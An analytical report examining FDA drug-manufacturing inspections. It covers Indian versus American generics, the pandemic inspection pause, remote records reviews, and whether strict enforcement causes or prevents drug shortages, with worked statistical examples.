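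The comparison also had to account for sales. Suppose the Indian version of a drug has 308 serious reports and the American version has 100, but the Indian version sells twice as much. Twice the sales should produce about 200 reports, so the excess is 54%, not 208%. The researchers adjusted for sales volume and other factors and found 54% more serious events for the Indian drugs, according to a press release from the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works. The events included hospitalizations, disabilities and a few deaths. The study counted only "unexpected" events, which should leave out many known side effects of a properly made drug.

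Generics that had been on the market for a long time accounted for the whole difference. This fits the researchers' explanation that cost-cutting harms quality. As more companies make a drug, its price falls, and a manufacturer may respond by buying cheaper ingredients or putting off maintenance. FDA's original approval of the drug doesn't guarantee that the factory works the same way ten years later.

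### Objections to the adverse event study

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug companies, rejected the findings. According to Deccan Herald, it said that FDA holds Indian and American generics to the same approval standards, and that European, British, Australian, Brazilian and Canadian regulators also inspect Indian plants. Shared approval standards are good evidence that Indian drugs aren't badly designed, but the study's claim is about what happens in factories after approval. Inspections by other regulators should help, but they don't explain why the matched drugs had more reports.

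The alliance makes a more serious criticism of the data, arguing that adverse event reports can't establish that one country's drugs are worse, because the reports are open to bias, don't prove that the drug caused the harm and don't show how many people took it.

The researchers partly addressed the last point by adjusting for sales. On the other points, Ball argues that errors in the data should fall randomly across Indian and American drugs, and so wouldn't produce such a large difference. Ball also prefers adverse events to recalls as a measure because people outside the company start the reports.

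Ball is right that random errors usually make a real difference harder to see, but these errors may not be random. Manufacturers pass on many of the reports that FDA receives, so a company with a busy complaints line or a cautious legal department could have more reports than another company whose drugs are equally good. If this is more common among Indian companies than American ones, some of the 54% difference has nothing to do with quality. If Indian companies are instead slower to forward complaints, the true difference would be larger.

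The study found the excess only in older drugs, which offers some protection against this problem, because a reporting habit that applied to a company's whole range should show up in newer drugs too. But the pattern could also arise because American plants that still make an old, cheap generic have survived years of competition that drove others out, and may be unusually well run. Some of the gap would then reflect which American plants are left.

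The alliance also says that the law already requires a full manufacturing address on every pack sold in the United States, apart from some store-brand products. If so, the researchers' extensive work to identify plants was unnecessary. But Galdin, working independently on the same problem, found that hospitals, wholesalers and sometimes even FDA can't tell which plant made a drug, because companies treat the information as a trade secret.

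FDA, however, said in a 2020 statement on the Senate Finance Committee's website that its laboratory tests had consistently shown that imported medicines meet American quality standards. The study and the statement could both be right if the tests covered few of the older drugs that drive the study's result, or looked for the wrong faults.

Even if Indian generics do cause more harm, the study can't show how much of it is due to advance notice, because India and the United States also differ in wages, suppliers, training and how far a drug travels to the patient. The working paper on notice found that Indian plants with announced inspections had significantly more serious adverse events than matched American plants with unannounced ones, but this comparison can't separate the effect of notice from other differences between the countries either.

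FDA's change of policy offers a better test. If advance notice lets bad plants continue poor practices, adverse events from drugs made at Indian plants that switched early to surprise inspections should fall relative to those from similar plants that switched later. John Gray, one of the researchers, warns against treating the results as a reason to end overseas production, since there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States.

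### Distance without a difference in notice

An older study helps separate the effect of distance from that of advance notice. In *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing* (2011), Gray, Roth and Leiblein compared drug plants in Puerto Rico with the same companies' plants on the US mainland. Puerto Rico is a US territory, and its plants are subject to domestic inspection. The Puerto Rican plants were still at greater risk of breaking the manufacturing rules.

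This suggests that running a plant far from headquarters can itself lower quality, perhaps because engineers visit less often and know-how is harder to pass on at a distance. Part of the gap between Indian and American generics might therefore remain even if the FDA treated the two countries' plants identically. But the study measured quality by inspection results, so it shows more compliance problems and doesn't show more harm to patients.

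Galdin studied a different kind of harm, shortages of injectable drugs sold in the United States from 2002 to 2019. Galdin combined confidential FDA records of plant locations with customs records to work out where companies made each drug. Drugs whose production had moved to Asia were 56% more likely to run short than their American-made counterparts, and their shortages lasted 130 days longer on average.

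A simple comparison like this could mislead, because companies may move drugs that are already having problems. Galdin tried to correct for this in two ways. One was to match each drug that moved with a similar one that stayed, and compare how their shortages changed after the move. By this method, moving offshore made a shortage 13% more likely.

The other method used predicted disease burdens in Asia. When a disease becomes more common there, the local market for drugs that treat it grows, which gives companies a reason to make them nearby. That reason has little to do with whether the American plant was in trouble. Galdin isolated the moves made for this reason and found that drugs whose production moved entirely to Asia became 54% more likely to go into shortage than before the move.

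Both methods find an effect in the same direction, but 13% and 54% are far apart. The disease method estimates the effect of complete moves, which could be larger than that of partial ones. It is also valid only if disease in Asia affects American shortages in no other way. This is doubtful, because when a disease spreads in Asia, manufacturers there may sell more of the drug locally and export less. The matched comparison can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. An effect between the two estimates is plausible, and the 56% in the paper's abstract looks like the top of the range.

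Galdin argues that moving offshore lets companies escape stricter oversight and take bigger risks with supply in exchange for lower costs. In Galdin's model, American buyers do little to discourage this, because they respond strongly to price and hardly at all to a supplier's record of shortages. Plants in Asia keep more stock in reserve than American plants, but lose more of their output when something goes wrong.

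Bringing production home therefore has mixed results in the model. A 10% tax break for American production lowers the average chance of a shortage by 7% but raises the expected share of demand that goes unmet by 10%, partly because spare stock costs more to keep at American plants. Penalties for suppliers that fail to deliver work much better, raising patients' access to the drugs by 30% to 48%.

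### Why failure rates do not rank countries

According to FDA, Indian plants failed inspections slightly less often than American ones in fiscal 2025, and Chinese plants failed least often of the three. The Indian result may be surprising, given the evidence on Indian generics.

| Location of plant | Inspections | NAI | VAI | OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 702 | 23.5% | 54.8% | 21.6% |
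| India | 207 | 22.2% | 59.9% | 17.9% |
| China | 163 | 27.6% | 64.4% | 8.0% |
| Europe | 103 | 9.7% | 79.6% | 10.7% |

India's rate is based on 37 OAIs, and the gap between it and the US rate could easily be due to chance. China's rate, based on 13 OAIs, is too low for chance to be a likely explanation. Even taken at face value, the table doesn't give a clear ranking, because Europe has one of the lowest OAI rates but also by far the smallest share of plants with a clean result.

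FDA also doesn't inspect a representative sample of plants in any country. It ranks plants by risk, and according to GAO, its model has adjusted the scores of plants in countries with better compliance records since fiscal 2021. A plant in one of those countries may need another risk factor to rank high enough for inspection. The plants FDA inspects there would then tend to be worse than the country's typical plant, making the country's compliance look closer to average than it is.

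The mix of factories differs too. Half of the American sites in FDA's catalog make medical gases such as oxygen, while none of the sites in India and China do. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, FDA's inspections in the United States rose from 432 to 702, while its foreign inspections barely changed. If many of the extra visits were to gas plants, the American OAI rate is weak evidence about factories that make tablets or injections.

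Advance notice alone could change how India, China and the United States rank by OAI rate. In fiscal 2025, FDA's India office announced about 53% of its inspections and its China office 81%. If these shares held for all inspections in each country, and surprise multiplies the odds of an OAI by 3.5 in both, then with no announced visits the OAI rate would have been about 27% in India, the worst of the three, and 18% in China, against 21.6% in the United States. If surprise only doubles the odds, the rates would be about 23% in India and 13% in China. These estimates are rough because FDA's foreign offices make only some of the visits and nobody has measured the effect of notice in China.

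Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The OAI rate for Indian companies fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, which the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance cites as a sign of progress. But 2014 was the first year of Lal's surprise inspections, which raised the rate, and by 2024 FDA was again announcing many of its visits. Indian plants may well have improved, but part of the fall could have come from FDA giving them more warning.

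The ranking of countries by how often inspections find serious problems has also changed over time. Citeline's *Despite Globalization, Three Quarters of Serious Issues FDA Found Were in US* reports that in fiscal 2009 to 2014, inspections in Asia were somewhat more likely than American ones to find serious problems. When FDA announced its expansion of surprise visits in May 2025, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home. That figure appears to cover all the products FDA regulates, including food, so it doesn't contradict the drug results for the same year.

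To compare countries fairly, FDA would have to choose plants at random in each country, give no advance notice and send teams of the same size. It would need about 250 inspections per country to distinguish an OAI rate of 15% from one of 25% with reasonable confidence, which is more than FDA and its foreign partners conducted in India in fiscal 2025.

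## What happened when inspections stopped in the pandemic

On March 18, 2020, FDA halted every inspection it didn't consider "mission-critical", citing the health of its staff (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Presses Pause on Domestic and Foreign Inspections for all FDA-Regulated Products*, 2020). Normal inspections resumed in the United States only in July 2021, and abroad from March 2022.

The pause is a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. FDA normally chooses which plants to inspect by risk, but in March 2020 it stopped visits because of the pandemic, regardless of each plant's condition. If inspections deter neglect or force repairs, conditions at the plants should have worsened once managers knew inspectors weren't coming.

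The pause in inspections affected nearly every plant at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. The pandemic also disrupted the plants through staff illness and sudden swings in demand. Inspection grades are the usual measure of compliance, so FDA lost much of its evidence about the plants when it would have been most useful.

### How far inspections fell

In the six months after the pause began, FDA made only three foreign drug inspections, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA's future inspection plans need to address issues presented by COVID-19 backlog*. GAO counted all drug inspections by fiscal year, including those FDA makes before approving a new product:

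| Fiscal year | Foreign | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

The main academic study of the pause is *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023), which uses data from 2012 to 2022. It found that foreign inspections in 2022 were still 79% below their 2019 level, and domestic inspections were 35% below. Drug manufacturing and imports did not fall by a similar amount, so Americans were taking about as much medicine as before from plants that the FDA inspected much less often.

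The drop was very large, but 79% may overstate it. That figure implies about 200 foreign inspections in calendar 2022, but GAO counted 276 in the fiscal year that ended that September and 621 in the next one. The researchers' data may be missing some inspections from late 2022.

Travel restrictions caused only part of the drop in inspections. Mexico reopened to travelers in 2020, but the FDA inspected no drug plants there until 2022, as Ridley notes in the Fuqua School of Business article *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections of Foreign Drug Manufacturers*. The FDA's budget and staffing had also held steady, and total inspection days had recovered, but investigators were spending those days at fewer plants. A typical inspection took 5 to 8 days before 2020 and 7 to 15 by 2022, according to Myshko (2023) in *FDA Site Inspections Decreased During Pandemic. Questions Continue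 about Drug Quality*.

### Why an unwatched plant might slip

In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used the results of successive FDA inspections to track how well drug plants kept to their quality routines. Adherence tended to decline over time, and an inspection halted the decline, so there was already reason to expect trouble when inspections stopped.

Anand's explanation, in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, is that people "inevitably get complacent" about following steps. A technician who skips a second check and sees nothing go wrong may well skip it again. Repeating a task doesn't necessarily make a factory better at it. An inspection reminds everyone what the written procedure requires.

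Mergers also appeared to cause decay, which Anand attributes to power struggles and fear of losing jobs. Acquisitions appeared to halt it, perhaps because the buyer is usually a healthier company with better quality systems. Plants decayed at very different rates. According to a summary in Pharma Manufacturing, those with the best records had senior managers who refused to relax the routines under cost pressure and ran their own internal checks.

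The statistical model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so each doubling of the gap, such as from one year to two or from two to four, has the same estimated effect. The model also lets the rate of decay depend on the plant's previous grade. The journal's *Erratum* to the paper corrects the sign of one of those estimates, for plants whose last result was a VAI.

FDA usually returns sooner to troubled plants, which would tend to link short gaps between inspections with bad grades. The researchers found the opposite, so this practice probably makes their finding stronger. But an investigator who returns after four years has four years of records to check, and might write up more problems even if the plant had not changed.

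It is also unclear how well the result applies to the plants that the FDA neglected most in the pandemic. In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), the economist Richard Manning notes that the data didn't allow comparisons beyond the United States and Europe. He also wanted separate results for injectable drugs, which are harder to make and store than tablets.

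### Worse plants, or a worse selection of plants

In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in an OAI ("official action indicated") rating. By 2021 both shares had roughly doubled (Eglovitch 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*). The increase is consistent with conditions at plants worsening, but also with FDA using its few remaining visits on the plants most likely to fail.

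During the pandemic, FDA clearly focused its inspections on plants with worse records. Cuddy and colleagues found that the plants it inspected were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as the plants it didn't, and they suggest that this may explain the rise in OAIs. Advance notice can't explain the rise, because FDA was giving it to American plants as well as foreign ones, which should have made problems harder to find.

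A rough calculation suggests that plants' past records explain only part of the rise in the OAI rate. Myshko reports that about 70% of pandemic inspections were return visits to plants with earlier deficiencies. If that was nearly twice the share among uninspected plants, about 40% of the uninspected plants had a bad record. Suppose that plants with a bad record also made up 40% of a normal year's inspections, and that they are three times as likely as other plants to get an OAI. Raising their share of inspections from 40% to 70% would increase the OAI rate by a third, from 14% to about 19%. Even if plants with clean records never got an OAI, the rate would reach only 24.5%, short of the 28% that a doubling implies. The normal share is probably higher than 40%, because FDA favors risky plants in normal years too, so the change in which plants were inspected would explain even less of the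 rise.

But the calculation treats all bad records alike, and FDA may have inspected the plants with the worst ones. In fiscal 2021 it also made more for-cause inspections than surveillance inspections. Longer visits may have turned up more faults. Together these could explain the rest of the increase even if no plant got worse.

Cuddy and colleagues also write that compliance falls as the time since the last inspection grows. This fits the decay explanation, but they could observe compliance only at the plants FDA chose to visit. To separate the two explanations, they would need routine surveillance inspections of plants with similar records but different gaps since the last inspection. FDA made only 115 surveillance inspections in fiscal 2021, which is very few to divide up this way.

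What happened next counts against a large decline. By fiscal 2023 the OAI share was back near its pre-pandemic level, according to GAO, even though many plants had by then gone longer without a visit than in 2021. If neglect had caused most of the rise, the share should have stayed high as investigators worked through the backlog. (The 18% for fiscal 2025 isn't comparable, because it excludes pre-approval inspections.)

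Compliance could still have declined somewhat without showing in the 2023 figure. The backlog forced FDA to visit plants it had not inspected for five years, which left fewer visits for the plants that its model ranked as most dangerous. Many of its investigators were also new, and Macher and colleagues found that investigators with less recent practice gave fewer OAIs. The most likely explanation is that FDA's choice of plants caused most of the jump, and that compliance slipped somewhat at some of the plants it did not inspect.

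Even a clear fall in compliance would not show that medicines got worse. Cuddy and colleagues did not measure the products themselves, and they write only that the delays "could have exposed" Americans to lower-quality products.

### Recalls during the pause

Drug recalls increased during the pandemic. FDA Law Blog's *CDER's FY 2021 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality (Part 1)* estimates from an FDA chart that there were about 300 in fiscal 2019, 700 in 2020 and 800 in 2021. FDA counted 912 in fiscal 2022. Gortler, a fellow at the Heritage Foundation, blames the end of routine visits and the remote reviews that replaced them in the commentary *Errant FDA Policy and Dramatic Rise of Device and Drug Recalls* (2026).

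The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. The biggest jump came in fiscal 2020, which was nearly half over when the pause began, and Gortler dates the move to remote inspection to January 2021. FDA's quality report for fiscal 2021 attributes that year's increase in the most serious recalls largely to methanol in hand sanitizer and benzene in products such as sunscreen. Around 2,300 sites registered as sanitizer makers that year, nearly 1,500 of them new. Problems at the new sites can't be the result of standards slipping at an old plant, though earlier inspections might have caught some of them.

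FDA's totals also count each recalled product separately, so one event can add a hundred recalls. Four events produced 37% of the recalls in fiscal 2022, according to FDA's report for that year. They included the two storage-temperature incidents and a contaminated ingredient that led to 51 recalls after its supplier recalled it.

Recall counts are also hard to interpret because inspections themselves lead to recalls. FDA compared 5,609 inspections with 1,220 recall events from fiscal 2017 to 2021, and found more class II recalls in the year after a surveillance inspection than at other times, whatever grade the plant received. FDA argues that many of these defects would have gone undetected without a visit. If so, pausing inspections would tend to reduce recalls while defective products stayed on sale, and even a steady number of recalls would not show that quality had held up.

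Defect reports from outside the factories changed little. FDA received 11,512 voluntary quality reports in fiscal 2021, about the same as the year before, and 7% more in fiscal 2022. Firms' own mandatory alerts about significant defects fell by 613 in fiscal 2022, but three makers of injectables accounted for 534 of that drop. This is some evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, at least in ways that people notice.

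As examples of what can go wrong, Ridley cites imported eye drops linked to four deaths in 2023 and contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, linked to 81 American deaths in 2008. The FDA inspected the eye drop plant after the outbreak and found that it had failed to follow procedures for preventing microbial contamination. But the heparin deaths came 12 years before the pause in inspections. Such disasters can happen without a pause, so one that happens during or after it is weak evidence that the pause was to blame.

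No published study appears to have traced recalls or adverse events plant by plant through the pause, but one would be feasible. Researchers could compare later defect reports and adverse events at plants that FDA happened to inspect in February 2020 with those at similar plants that were due for inspection in April and may have waited years. They would need FDA's confidential schedule to know which plants were due, and would have to leave out recalls that an inspection had prompted.

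### Reviewing records from a distance

FDA continued some oversight without visiting plants. Since 2012 it has had the power to demand a plant's records instead of inspecting in person, but it rarely did this before the pandemic. One example was a group of 10 plants in places with travel warnings. In fiscal 2021 it assessed 288 plants this way, two and a half times the number of surveillance inspections it made in person. These reviews led to 21 import alerts, or about 7 for every 100 plants. FDA also classified 139 inspections by foreign partner regulators, and from April 2021 it offered some plants a remote evaluation by live video.

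Records reviews can catch some bad plants. In January 2021 FDA sent its first warning letter based solely on requested records, to a hand sanitizer maker. But a reviewer sees only what the plant sends, and some Indian plants had been forging their paperwork before investigators arrived. A remote review gives such a plant plenty of time to forge records, with no risk that an investigator will walk into the laboratory unannounced. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights, GAO warned in 2021 that these tools were "not a comprehensive or long-term substitute" for inspections.

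FDA's records-based surveillance reviews fell to 49 in fiscal 2022, while it conducted 328 surveillance inspections in person. Gortler's claim that FDA now conducts most inspections remotely is therefore wrong for drug plants. FDA told GAO that it would largely reserve remote reviews for more targeted uses.

### How far inspection has recovered

The FDA made more than 1,300 quality inspections in fiscal 2019, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. The fiscal 2025 total was close to that because of the jump in domestic inspections.

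The annual total also shows little about which plants FDA has missed. In 2024 the Associated Press matched public inspection records from before the pandemic with later visits. About 2,000 plants, most of them in the United States, had not had a follow-up, according to Newsday. They made up 42% of the registered plants that FDA had routinely inspected before May 2019. Under FDA's guidelines, a gap of five years or more is a significant risk.

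Staff shortages slowed the recovery. GAO found that vacancies for drug investigators rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. FDA hired 105 people into its general pool of about 230 positions between October 2021 and June 2024, and lost the same number. The overseas offices were worse off, with four of seven investigator posts empty in India and seven of nine in China. New recruits can't fill those posts quickly because investigators start with domestic inspections and need experience before working abroad.

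Investigators leave because of travel, pay, poor training, workload and the strain on their private lives. The FDA planned to improve pay and training but not to fully address the other causes, because less travel and lighter workloads could mean fewer inspections. Richardson and Snow (2026) report in *One Day at a Time* that cuts to the federal workforce in 2025 spared the investigators but removed many support staff, including people who arranged foreign trips.

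In May 2026, FDA announced its latest attempt to stretch its staff, a pilot of one-day visits to low-risk sites selected with the help of AI. It said it had already made about 46 of these visits, which covered food and clinical research as well as medical products. Investigators don't have to tell the site that they plan to stay only a day, and they can extend the visit if they find something serious. FDA planned to run the pilot until the end of September 2026 and described the visits as an addition to standard inspections.

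Most of the early visits ended in a rating of "no action indicated" (NAI), which is hard to interpret. FDA had picked sites with strong records, so good results were likely, and a one-day visit may be too short to find a well-hidden problem. FDA could check whether these visits missed problems by sending a full team soon afterwards to a random sample of the sites that passed.

If Anand and colleagues are right about decay, a short visit could be worthwhile even if it finds little. Expecting an investigator gives managers a reason to keep the routines going, and a one-day visit may provide much of that incentive at a fraction of the cost of a two-week inspection. But if inspections work mainly by uncovering faults that managers have missed or concealed, many short visits will be a poor replacement for fewer thorough ones.

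## Whether strict enforcement causes drug shortages

Strict oversight could leave patients without medicines, because a plant that fails an inspection may have to stop a production line for repairs, and its competitors may not have the capacity to make up the difference. GAO (2014) found that the immediate cause of a shortage was generally a manufacturer halting or slowing production to fix quality problems. Shortages may delay or interrupt patients' treatment. Managing them can cost American hospitals more than $600 million a year, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Recommendation 3 Enhance Supply Chain Oversight* (2025).

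This doesn't show that FDA caused the shortages. A firm that finds glass in its vials has to stop production even without an inspection. To judge enforcement, researchers need to know how many shortages it causes that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and how many it prevents by getting plants repaired in time.

### The reasons FDA gives

*An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026), a set of FDA slides, breaks down new shortages from 2022 to 2024 by reason. Quality problems or manufacturing delays account for 42% and increased demand for 32%. Another 10% come from a lack of active ingredients, 4% from natural disasters or public health emergencies, and 4% from firms discontinuing a product. These add up to only 92%. Twum attributes the gap to rounding, but rounding five figures can account for at most 2.5 points, so the breakdown probably omits some reasons.

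The 42% includes shortages caused by machine breakdowns and by faults that firms found themselves, so enforcement can have caused only part of it. But enforcement could have contributed to the other categories. If an import ban on an ingredient plant caused a shortage, FDA might record the cause as a lack of ingredients. When one manufacturer stops production, its customers turn to other suppliers or substitute drugs, and FDA might record the resulting shortage as increased demand.

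An FDA task force attributed 62% of shortages from 2013 to 2017 to quality problems. That share later fell to 42%, which doesn't necessarily mean that factories improved. For example, if quality problems caused 62 shortages in both periods while shortages from other causes rose from 38 to 86, the quality share would fall from 62% to 42%.

Califf writes that plant shutdowns through FDA regulatory action are not common. More often, the firm itself decides to stop production. The director of FDA's drug center has urged manufacturers to talk to the agency's shortage staff before making rash decisions during or just after an inspection (Pink Sheet, *Don’t Stop Manufacturing Because Of An Inspection, FDA’s Cavazzoni Says*). An inspection can therefore lead to a shortage even when FDA wants production to continue.

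### GAO's study of injectable drugs

The best-known evidence for the worry that strict enforcement causes shortages is GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2016), which examined sterile injectable drugs. These drugs are hard to make because the whole process must stay free of contamination, and they run short more often than other medicines. GAO's statistical analysis looked for factors associated with shortages of two groups of them, anti-infective and cardiovascular drugs, from 2012 to 2014.

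GAO found that a drug was more likely to be in shortage if its number of suppliers had fallen, if at least one plant making it had received a warning letter, or if a generic version was on sale. GAO's summary calls these associations strong but doesn't give their size. *Who's Responsible for Drug Shortages?* (Dinerstein, 2017) calls the fall in suppliers the largest factor.

GAO also counted warning letters and new shortages by fiscal year. The figures below come from DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Sterile Manufacturing and Drug Shortages*, with each letter counted in the year of the inspection that led to it.

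| Fiscal year | New shortages of sterile injectables | Warning letters to sterile injectable plants | Warning letters to other drug plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 54 | 1 | 16 |
| 2008 | 84 | 5 | 26 |
| 2009 | 61 | 6 | 28 |
| 2010 | 130 | 11 | 45 |
| 2011 | 147 | 11 | 45 |
| 2012 | 88 | 5 | 22 |
| 2013 | 74 | 8 | 42 |

Injectable shortages and letters to injectable plants rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). But injectable shortages also have a correlation of about 0.75 with letters to other plants, and a letter to a tablet factory can't close an injectables line. FDA may have become stricter everywhere, or the whole industry may have deteriorated. Seven years of totals aren't enough to tell which.

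A few enforcement actions can account for a large share of a year's drug shortages. Between fiscal 2010 and 2012, seven sterile injectable plants that had received warning letters slowed or stopped production, and widespread shortages followed. One plant's voluntary shutdown reportedly led to actual or potential shortages of more than 100 drugs, and another plant made more than 300. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Structural Causes of Drug Shortages in Korea*, participants raised the same concern, noting that regulators who find manufacturing violations may suspend every product made at a plant.

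All seven plants had a history of trouble meeting manufacturing standards, and Dinerstein notes that inspectors had found glass and metal shavings in products. GAO warned that growing manufacturing problems could have caused both the letters and the shortages.

According to *GAO on Drug Shortages* (Brennan, 2016), FDA officials disputed that the letters caused shortages. They said that reports of particles in injectable drugs had prompted many of the inspections. GAO checked whether for-cause inspections had risen and fallen with letters and shortages, and found no clear trend. The officials also said that some shortages have nothing to do with manufacturing. In an earlier analysis, GAO had put these at 30% of shortages from January 2011 to June 2013, which still leaves most shortages attributable to manufacturing problems.

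Later evidence on warning letters is mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASHP* cites a 2021 study by Vizient, a hospital purchasing group, in which plants with many manufacturing violations were more likely to have a shortage. It also cites an expert's estimate that companies with recent warning letters made the drugs for more than a quarter of generic prescriptions. Those drugs were reaching patients, so a warning letter doesn't always stop a company's supply, though the letter may concern only one of its plants. Socal's *Global production of APIs experiencing US drug shortages* reports on a study of plants that make active ingredients. Plants whose ingredients were in shortage were very large, but they didn't differ from other plants in whether they had received a warning letter or when FDA had last inspected them.

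### Do shortages follow inspections?

Stomberg (2018), in *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity*, tested whether shortages become more common in the months after FDA steps up its activity. The study used monthly counts of new shortages from the University of Utah Drug Information Service, split into injectable and non-injectable drugs. The equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

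y(t) = a + b₀X(t) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₆X(t−6) + c × injectable + error

Here y(t) is the number of new shortages in a month, and X(t) is the number of inspections that month in which FDA cited a violation. X(t−1) is the number of such inspections one month earlier, and so on back to six months earlier. The last term before the error allows injectables to have more shortages in general.

Taken together, the citation counts predicted shortages, and a result this strong would be very unlikely by chance (p below 0.0001). The seven b's add up to about 0.14, so if FDA cited violations at ten more inspections every month, the model would predict 1.4 more new shortages a month in each of the two drug groups. An average month had 41 such inspections and about five new shortages per group, so about a quarter more inspections with citations goes with about a quarter more new shortages.

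That would be a large effect if it were causal. But citations explained only 16% of the variation in shortages, and Stomberg advises caution about the individual estimates because the model leaves out other likely causes. The total number of inspections was a weaker predictor than citations. When the model included six months of earlier inspections, the relationship between inspections and shortages was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14), although Stomberg had fewer years of data on inspections than on citations.

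The equation also has no term for a general trend over time, so it would show a link between citations and shortages even if both were rising for separate reasons. And Stomberg couldn't match inspections to drugs, so the plants that FDA cited in March may not have made any of the drugs that ran short in May.

The timing does not fit well with formal penalties being the main cause. In the basic model, the clearest single association appears two months after the inspection, and a warning letter usually takes longer than that. An effect that early would have to come from the firm's own reaction to the investigators' findings. Alternatively, the faults that led to the citation may also have stopped production.

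Stomberg argues that if stricter oversight does cause shortages, the effect should be temporary. Suppose manufacturers expect an inspection every four years and spend only as much on quality as that schedule requires. If FDA starts inspecting every two years, it will catch more of them unprepared and more production lines will stop. Once manufacturers know the new schedule, they'll invest more and the extra shortages should fade, provided prices can rise enough to pay for the improvements.

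Later figures are loosely consistent with this. FDA gave an OAI in 4.8% of the drug quality inspections in Stomberg's data, which cover October 2008 to March 2013, compared with 18% in fiscal 2025. Yet new shortages fell from 257 in 2011 to 136 in 2015, and GAO reports that they have generally declined again since 2020, although shortages now last longer. If every OAI added to shortages permanently, new shortages would probably have increased. But much else changed over those years, including FDA's efforts to prevent shortages.

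### How an instrumental variable works

Researchers can avoid selection effects by using an instrumental variable, something that changes which plants get an OAI but has no other connection to shortages, a little like a lottery.

Suppose, as an invented example, that FDA has strict and lenient investigators and assigns them to plants in rotation. Each type inspects 100 plants. Because of the rotation, both groups of plants contain the same mix: 10 terrible plants that would get an OAI from any investigator, 20 borderline plants that would get one only from a strict investigator, and 70 sound plants that would never get one.

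| Plants in each group | Run short after a lenient inspection | Run short after a strict inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 terrible | 6 | 6 |
| 20 borderline | 8 | 4 |
| 70 sound | 6 | 6 |
| All 100 | 20 | 16 |

Researchers can't see which plants are borderline. They see only that strict investigators gave 30 OAIs and lenient ones 10, and that 16 plants ran short in one group and 20 in the other. From this they can calculate

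effect of an OAI = (16% − 20%) / (30% − 10%) = −0.2

For borderline plants, an OAI lowers the chance of a shortage by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 20%.

An OAI halves the risk of a shortage at the plants where the grade was in doubt, but a simple comparison of all 200 plants would make it appear to more than triple the risk. Of the 40 plants with an OAI, 16 (40%) had a shortage, compared with 20 of the other 160 (12.5%).

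The calculation is valid only if strict and lenient investigators visit similar plants, and if strictness affects shortages only through the OAI. It also measures the effect only at borderline plants. The worst plants get an OAI from strict and lenient investigators alike, so the estimate would still be −0.2 even if an OAI had doubled their shortages from 3 to 6.

Finding a suitable instrument is often the hardest part of using instrumental variables. Galdin's study of offshoring used predicted disease burdens in Asia. Stomberg considered the method for FDA inspections and suggested that changes in the agency's leadership might work as an instrument, but the available data covered too few of them.

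### The finding that an OAI prevents shortages

Wang, Ball, Anand and Park used an instrumental variable in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* and found that an OAI reduces the risk of later shortages. Milder outcomes also reduce it, but by less. The researchers conclude that FDA need not avoid giving an OAI for fear of causing a shortage.

Plants with a VAI were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage over the next 12 months, and plants with an OAI were 96.4% less likely, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), an article from the University of Illinois business school, where two of the researchers work. The team combined 20 years of FDA inspection records, obtained through a freedom of information request, with the University of Utah's shortage data.

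Wang argues that badly run plants tend to both fail inspections and have interruptions in production. When an inspection exposes the problems, the plant usually makes its processes more consistent as well, which makes later interruptions less likely. This is plausible because a worn-out filling machine, for example, can both contaminate vials and break down, and replacing it would fix both problems.

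A reduction of 96.4% is hard to believe as a general figure, though. It would mean, for example, that an OAI cuts a plant's chance of a shortage from 20% to 0.7%. Inspections of sterile injectable plants in fiscal 2010 to 2012 led to 27 warning letters, and seven of the plants, about a quarter, slowed or stopped production, causing widespread shortages. If an OAI had cut their risk by 96.4% to reach that level, their risk without it would have been over 700%, which is impossible. If the percentage refers to odds instead, their risk without it would have been about 91%. These were among the worst plants in the worst years for injectables, so the estimate may be closer to the truth for an ordinary plant on the borderline of an OAI.

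### Whether the instrument could mislead

Neither the paper's abstract nor the Gies article names the instrument, but the paper's bibliography suggests two possibilities. The researchers may have used the timing of inspections, since the bibliography lists studies of how people's work varies with the day of the week and of the "fresh start" effect, in which the beginning of a new period motivates people to do better. Or they may have used the investigator's strictness, since it also lists Macher and colleagues' study of differences between FDA investigators.

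The weekday an inspection starts would be a reasonable instrument, since it is unlikely to directly affect a plant's output months later. The weekday it ends would be worse, because investigators tend to stay longer when they find serious problems. The time of year would also be risky. Investigators might be stricter in January because of a fresh start, but demand for some drugs also rises then because of flu season.

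Another difficulty is that timing probably has only a small effect on grades. With a weak instrument, even a tiny violation of the assumptions can make the estimated effect very large or reverse its sign. Suppose the instrument also changes the shortage rate by 1 percentage point through some other route. If it changes the OAI rate by 20 points, as in the invented example, the estimate is off by 1/20, or 5 percentage points. If it changes the OAI rate by only 2 points, the estimate is off by 1/2, or 50 points.

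An investigator's strictness would be a much stronger instrument, because Macher and colleagues found that grades depend heavily on the investigator. But a strict investigator probably also demands more repairs from plants that end up with a VAI, and those repairs could prevent shortages too. If the repairs accounted for two of the four shortages prevented in the example, the true effect of an OAI would be half the estimate. Strict inspection would still have prevented all four, so this problem matters less for deciding whether FDA should be strict than for estimating the effect of the formal grade.

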